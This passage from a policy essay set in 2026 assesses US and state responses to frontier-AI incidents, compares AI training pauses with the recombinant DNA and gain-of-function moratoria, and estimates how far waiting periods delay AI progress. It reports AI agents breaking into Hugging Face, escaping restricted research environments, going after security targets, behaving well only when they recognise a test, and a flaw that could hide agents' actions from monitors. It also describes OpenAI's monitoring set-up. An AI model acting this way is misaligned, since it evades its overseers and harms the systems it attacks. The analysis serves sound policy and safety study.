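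Other legislators had wanted binding rules before either event. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in the autumn of 2025, which would make government testing of frontier models mandatory. It covered loss of control and "scheming behavior" by AI systems, months before OpenAI's agents provided an example. September's Stop Rogue AI Act is more clearly a response to the incident, because its sponsors cited Hugging Face when they announced it. But it would require much less than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, directing the federal standards agency to develop guidelines for tracking and controlling agents.

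Kingdon's account of policy windows fits this sequence well. Legislators had proposals ready, and the incident gave them a reason to act. Congress still did not pass a law. Eleven bills split off from the June draft cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was pending in another committee. Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not rush AI legislation, and the House soon left for the election campaign.

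In September, Hawley also opened an inquiry into the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). At the end of the month, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed a wider investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) says that investigation started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

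### Promises and binding rules

President Trump did not want to slow AI down. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His administration still took a series of measures that autumn, but these and the June measures placed very few legal duties on the companies that train frontier models.

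| 2026 | Federal measure | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on early access | Federal agencies; developers may choose to take part |
| 12 June | Export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, for 18 days |
| 25 September | US–China channel for AI incidents | No company; the two governments agree to talk |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Nobody; companies make voluntary promises |
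| 29 September | Executive order on terminology | Federal agencies |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Nobody; it advises the president |
| November | Chip export rule and additions to a trade blacklist | Companies that sell chips or rent out computing power |

The accord was the most direct response to the summer's incidents. The companies promised to let independent auditors check whether their systems worked as intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking in "unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Unintended hacking is close to what happened at Hugging Face. The promises are voluntary, so the government cannot fine a company for breaking them.

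The accord was not an order, but on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, as STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports.

The Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due in about February 2027. It will also review how the government learns of AI incidents, but the improvements it recommends are to be made under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton was mainly worried about losing the race, saying that "the risk of not being first is high."

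The channel with China came out of a summit between Trump and President Xi, and the two sides were to talk again by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other, but it does not limit what either may build. Four days later Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, as Cybernews reported.

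State law was more demanding. California's law on frontier developers was in force by January. In early 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, Illinois passed SB 315, which Amodei counts among the transparency laws. Saxena reports that the FRONTIER Act would replace these laws and New York's with federal rules. A visible incident could therefore weaken existing binding rules if Congress responded by passing milder ones.

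### Voters and the new Congress

The American public seems to have reacted less than officials did. The Pew Research Center's measure of concern had barely changed by June 2026, two months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The announcement had badly frightened bankers and security officials, but most people had no reason to follow news about software flaws. Pew's survey was too early to pick up any effect of Hugging Face.

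By the midterm elections of 3 November, AI had become a campaign issue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That question comes much closer to measuring political priority than any that pollsters had asked after ChatGPT's release.

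The poll question combined two subjects, so a voter who blamed a data center for her electricity bill would have given the same answer as one who feared rogue agents. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, which suggests that many were thinking of the buildings. This gives some support to the idea that people respond to what they can see, since a data center is the one part of frontier AI development that takes up space in their town. Limits on data centers could also slow AI, whatever the voters' reasons. There is no earlier poll to compare this one with, so we cannot tell from it how much the events of the summer contributed.

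The elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts them at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so to pass a law Democrats will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

Some Republicans may be willing to act. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI incidents quickly and tell Congress what caused them. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would also make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models. The public cannot observe the danger of that use inside companies,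 and no product launch had brought it to Congress's attention. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

Fear of foreign spying prompted the most concrete federal action of the autumn, and moved the government further in a month than fear of rogue AI had since July. After a scandal over Nvidia's links to a customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent such chips abroad, and added seven companies to its trade blacklist. Members of both parties wanted to put stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

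### Can disclosure replace release?

The response to Mythos Preview is good evidence that an AI system can get the attention of at least the executive branch without a general release. Bessent and Powell did not need to use the model because they had Anthropic's account, which was soon supported by the British tests, the partners' warnings and a growing list of confirmed flaws. The Hugging Face case also shows that an accident during testing can get Congress's attention even when there is no product. The claim that governments become aware only through deployment is therefore wrong if it means that each new danger needs its own general release before governments notice it.

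Supporters of the visibility argument can answer that these officials had lived with chatbots for more than three years, so by April 2026 a claim that AI could break into a bank sounded plausible. Britain's institute, which confirmed much of what Anthropic said, exists because of the attention that followed ChatGPT. On this reading, governments heeded later disclosures because ChatGPT's general release in 2022 had led them to take AI seriously.

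Governments did little when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, but they reacted differently to Mythos Preview. Greater familiarity with AI could explain the change, but greater danger could explain it just as well, because GPT-2 wrote passable news articles while Mythos Preview found ways into the world's most widely used software. The American chip controls of October 2022 count against the familiarity explanation, since officials imposed them before ChatGPT was released.

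Both explanations are probably partly true. National security officials seem able to act on reports and demonstrations, and are more likely to believe them once AI is familiar. It's much less clear that legislators can, since neither event had produced a federal law by December. But AI was already familiar by 2026, and a slowdown that began then would not have changed that.

Hacking may also be an unusually easy danger to demonstrate. Governments have dealt with it for decades, testers can prove that a flaw exists, and a few weeks of private access may be enough for companies to repair their software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that defences against biological weapons, such as vaccines and stockpiles of equipment, take far longer to prepare. A warning a few weeks before a release would therefore be of little use. Evaluators also could hardly show officials a working pathogen to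 convince them of the danger.

### If training had stopped

A rule that only delayed general releases would have changed little about either event, because neither system was on general sale. But if the leading developers had stopped training more capable models at the end of 2025, Mythos Preview would probably not have existed in April, and OpenAI might not have had the research model behind most of the attack in July. Opponents of a pause are right that this would have deprived governments of two of the most persuasive pieces of evidence they have had, but it would also have prevented the danger that the evidence was about.

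Suppose a six-month pause had delayed these events by six months and officials had reacted at the same speed. Anthropic would have announced its model in October, and the executive order would have followed in early December, fitting the technology no better or worse than it did in June. But the political calendar would not have moved. The break-in would have happened in January 2027, too late to influence the midterm elections but just as a new Congress was beginning its work.

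Officials could still have gathered evidence during the pause by testing the models they had. Claude Opus 4.6, which was on general sale, already completed 16 of the 32 steps in the British institute's simulated attack. A good tester could have explained to the Treasury what completing the other 16 would mean. It is much less clear whether Bessent would have called in the banks over a model that completed only half the steps.

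## What pauses have been used for

Delay helps policy only if somebody uses the time to build something. Biologists and the agencies that fund them have twice stopped a line of research and written rules before restarting it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own work.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In 1973 a simpler method made such work possible in many more laboratories, and scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Berg chaired the committee it set up.

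In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Along with the request to stop, they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biomedical research, to appoint a committee to assess the risks and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

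Researchers seem to have complied, and the NIH appointed its committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but that a few experiments with the most dangerous organisms should wait. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, and others relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Those bacteria did not exist yet, so scientists spent part of the time developing them.

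The NIH committee met the day after Asilomar and took another sixteen months to produce rules. It tightened an early draft after some biologists protested that it was too lax. The NIH's director then held a public hearing and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter. They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and prohibited some experiments. They were binding on researchers with NIH money but voluntary for companies. The NIH could revise them without going to Congress, which made them the kind of easily corrected rules Collingridge favored. It began relaxing them in 1978, as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

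Critics fault the moratorium for opposite reasons. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, later regretted it, thinking it had obstructed research to prevent an imaginary danger. The historians Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright objected that the scientists had defined the problem too narrowly. The organisers of Asilomar limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, so a small group of experts decided which questions the rules would address. The NIH was also regulating research it funded. Enforcement relied heavily on researchers' honesty, and in 1977 it emerged that a team at the University of California had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH certified it.

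Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in those years and passed none. The moratorium produced a working system of rules but no statute. It also did nothing to stop governments that wanted to cheat. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference while their government was secretly starting a programme to make weapons using genetic engineering.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

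In 2011 two teams of virologists, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, in order to learn which mutations might start a pandemic. Critics feared that the experiments themselves could cause one. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year from January 2012. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had several safety lapses. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

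On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, according to the NIH's director, Francis Collins, and the NIH later made exceptions for ten of them. Some of the ten aimed to develop animals for testing MERS treatments, and virologists had complained that a definition covering such work was too broad.

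Before the pause began, officials had assigned the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government, to recommend a policy, and the National Academies to hold public meetings. The NIH paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for an assessment of the risks and benefits, which ran to more than a thousand pages, and commissioned a separate study of the ethics. The board made its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, eleven days before President Obama left office. That December, the health department finished its review framework, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day, after 38 months.

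The framework required a panel in the health department to review any proposed research likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen before the department funded it. The panel considered, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method.

The results were disappointing for such a long pause. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, partly because the funding agencies decided which proposals to send it. In 2019 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Tom Inglesby criticised the department for approving bird flu experiments without publishing its reasons or naming the reviewers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the department had never explained what "reasonably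 anticipated" meant, though that phrase determined which research needed a review. The framework also didn't apply to research the department didn't fund. The tighter restrictions didn't come until 2025, after the COVID-19 pandemic.

### How AI differs

Neither technology was in public use when officials wrote the rules. Nobody could buy a recombinant product in 1976, and the first recombinant medicine, human insulin, won American approval only in 1982. The public has never used gain-of-function research. Officials acted on scientists' warnings, published experiments and laboratory accidents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that policy moves only after deployment. But the visibility argument has some support here. The funding pause came three years after the ferret experiments and a few months after the accidents, so officials may have needed to see something go wrong.

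These officials' task was also much easier than regulating frontier AI. They mostly decided how to use public money, and a funder can stop a project by withholding a grant, but investors and customers pay for frontier AI. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists in public institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. By that standard, AI is well past the best time for a meeting like Asilomar.

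A pause in AI development also differs from one in biology because the developer may return to more chips and better training methods, while the biologist returns to much the same equipment. Existing models can also help with research during the pause. Biologists could test a safeguard by counting how many weakened bacteria survived, but nobody can measure an AI system's intentions so directly. A system that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts.

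A government enforcing a pause on AI would have far fewer places to inspect than the NIH did, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, whereas any well-equipped university could join pieces of DNA. But the government would first need the legal power to give orders to companies, while the NIH could rely on its power to withhold funding.

### OpenAI's two pauses

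The companies' own pauses in 2026 were much shorter and covered only part of their work.

| Company | What it stopped or postponed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
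| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Agents mostly learn to use tools at this stage, so they also get most of their chances to break out then.

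According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face the company stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI used the two-week pause to attack its own research systems in search of weaknesses and to extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and product work continued.

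The pause led OpenAI to isolate risky work from the internet and from its other systems. It also led to a new monitor that checks the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more capable AI investigators. The aim is to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Committing that computing power on a continuing basis is probably a better sign of commitment than two weeks of delay.

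OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reported better behaviour. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, along with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after those targets in 56 percent of tests when its safeguards were off, while Astra never did. But Astra can often tell when it is being tested, which weakens this evidence.

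Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause had delayed Astra's release by some weeks, but nobody outside OpenAI had seen the original schedule. METR and Redwood had reviewed one week in July, well before OpenAI finished the changes.

No public body seems to have used the August pause to write a rule. Congress is usually away for most of that month. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, one day after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The nearest thing to a legislative proposal came from OpenAI, which asked California to strengthen its law on frontier developers by requiring monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, the stages at which OpenAI's own agents had escaped.

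The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used without its monitors noticing.

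This work also helped other people. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the source code in February without realising that the error was a security risk, and had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the risk, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

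Outside checks remained limited. OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, three weeks after it restarted. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products. The two groups said they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported.

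The White House Accord was signed on 29 September, two days before training resumed, so one public measure appeared during a pause. But eleven days is too short for the pause to have affected the negotiations much, and the accord contains only voluntary promises. OpenAI later said that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards for that reason, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Regulators could supply the missing information if the law made every developer report its safety measures to them, but the September pause did nothing to bring such a law closer.

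### Anthropic's training delay

In mid-August Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated this as a reversal of OpenAI's and Anthropic's usual roles. But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

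In the later delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next flagship model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work over several months and was moving more than a hundred others. The company had also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment in January.

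Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Nobody else saw the November date or will see the January start, and the company decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. That makes the claim more credible, because a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors, but it does not let anyone check how Anthropic used the time.

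Evaluators inside the company could do so. METR had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Amodei reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, as he promised. But METR's November report dealt mainly with how fast AI was improving. Zvi Mowshowitz says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access employees have, partly because both have commercial secrets to protect.

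Anthropic also did not tie the delay to anything a government was doing. Amodei's November essay sets out principles for a law, but Tech Trenches points out that it includes no bill text and names no sponsor for the speed limit he wants. Six weeks earlier, Politico had reported on a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. Under that bill, according to Tech Trenches, a court could have stopped a model only at the Commerce Department's request, and only to prevent an imminent disaster that threatened to cost over $1 billion or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

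Public bodies made much better use of Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos, which Amodei has said lasted from February to June. During those months the Treasury warned the banks, the British institute tested the model, and the White House wrote an executive order. They could do this because Anthropic told them about the model and let some of them examine it. OpenAI's pauses gave officials nothing comparable to work on. The Mythos delay did not slow capability development, though, so it is better evidence for combining restricted release with disclosure than for pausing training.

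### Amodei's waiting period

The November essay also proposed the 60-to-90-day wait described earlier, which would apply each time a developer wanted to use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the wait, staff can use the new model for security and safety research.

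The waiting period is meant to stop what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding. It would give people time to study each model before it helps build the next one. The rest of his framework would support this by requiring companies to assess the risks when they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before they sell it. Officials could also block internal use. Such a law would clearly cover the stage of development that the EU's AI Act may miss.

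Anthropic's experiment has none of these mechanisms. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities work, and that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone checks what staff do during the 14 days. The distinction is hard to draw even in good faith, because a better method for finding a model's mistakes may also make the next model more capable.

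### How much time these measures add

On 1 December, Lifland estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, which tracks how quickly AI takes over research and how much that speeds up later research. He gave results for two milestones: AI that is as good at AI research as the best people and could fully automate it, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
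|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland's median estimate was that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate.

The waiting period has a limited effect because research continues with the previous model, which is usually only a little worse. Some rough arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose AI's help makes research 1 + a times as fast as it would be without AI, and that a doubles every D months. If developers have to use models that are W months old, the pace falls to

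1 + a × 2^(−W/D)

If a is 0.7, research runs 1.7 times as fast. With a doubling time of four months, a two-month wait lowers that to about 1.5 times, so progress that would have taken a year takes about 13.6 months. A 14-day wait adds only about 12 days.

The wait delays progress more as AI does more of the research. If AI made research ten times as fast, the same two-month wait would add more than four months to what would have been a year of progress. This helps explain why Lifland's estimates are larger for the later milestone. The total delay can also exceed the length of any one wait, because the rule applies again to each new model.

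During the six-week delay to pretraining, Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and designing experiments. When the large run starts, it can use anything the company has learned in the meantime, so most of the six weeks is not lost. If all research had stopped as well, the time lost would have been much closer to six weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures model themselves and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These delays are longer than most of Lifland's, partly because superintelligence comes later in the process. Both are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain by pacing development. Because both analyses use the same model, neither is independent evidence for the other.

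### How far to trust the estimates

Lifland calls his assumptions generous. He supposes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A developer could weaken Amodei's version by making many improvements that each fall just below the threshold. Lifland also assumes that Anthropic keeps to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. If other companies don't wait, one of them may reach the milestone first.

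The model had also just failed to predict an important change. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, the figure used in the example above. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of this happening by November. They could not say with confidence what had gone wrong.

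If AI made research only 1.2 times as fast, the two-month wait in the example would add about 19 days to a year of progress instead of seven weeks. The model's starting point is also uncertain. It originally relied on METR's measurements of task length, but nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before a company could do without human programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they now preferred to work from how much AI speeds up programming.

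Forecasts of when research will be fully automated also vary. By November, everyone in the AI Futures Project expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, but their individual methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance that it happens in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent. The AI Futures Project wants a long pause, so it has some reason to find short ones inadequate. Even so, a 60-day wait would give legislators the time they usually take only if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

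### Days against years

The comparison with policy is fairly stark, even allowing for large errors in the model.

| Delay or process | Time |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities after the six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days later |
| Automated AI research under a 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview to Trump's executive order | 8 weeks |
| Automated AI research under a 60–90-day wait | About 2 months later |
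| Super Intelligence Force's report | 120 days |
| Berg's letter to the NIH guidelines | 23 months |
| Gain-of-function pause to the review framework | 38 months |
| Proposal of the EU AI Act to its entry into force | About 40 months |

Two months is long enough for an executive order, or for an agency to use powers it already has, but it is only about a twentieth of the time the EU needed. The scientific pauses fitted their purpose better because officials decided when to end them. The NIH kept the gain-of-function pause in place until the health department had a framework. OpenAI itself decided when it was satisfied enough to restart training, and Anthropic plans to do the same.

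When the added time is so short, a pause's effect on officials' effort may matter more than the time itself. As noted earlier, a slowdown leaves a government better prepared if officials keep working at more than T/(T + d) of their former pace, where T is the time remaining and d the time added. If a year remains before AI research is fully automated, a two-month waiting period helps as long as officials keep up more than 86 percent of their pace. With a delay of two and a half days, they have to keep up more than 99 percent. A headline about a pause that short would therefore do more harm than the delay did good if it led Congress to relax by even one percent, and would do more good than the delay if it made officials slightly more alert.

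A waiting period could still be worth much more than the delay itself if a law gave an agency work to do during it. Examiners would get 60 to 90 days with each important new model before its developer used it to build the next one, and they could extend the period if they found a problem. This would resemble the review panel for gain-of-function research, though ideally the agency would publish its reasons and have a clearer rule about which cases it reviews. Anthropic's 14-day period is for its own researchers, and no official has a role in it yet.
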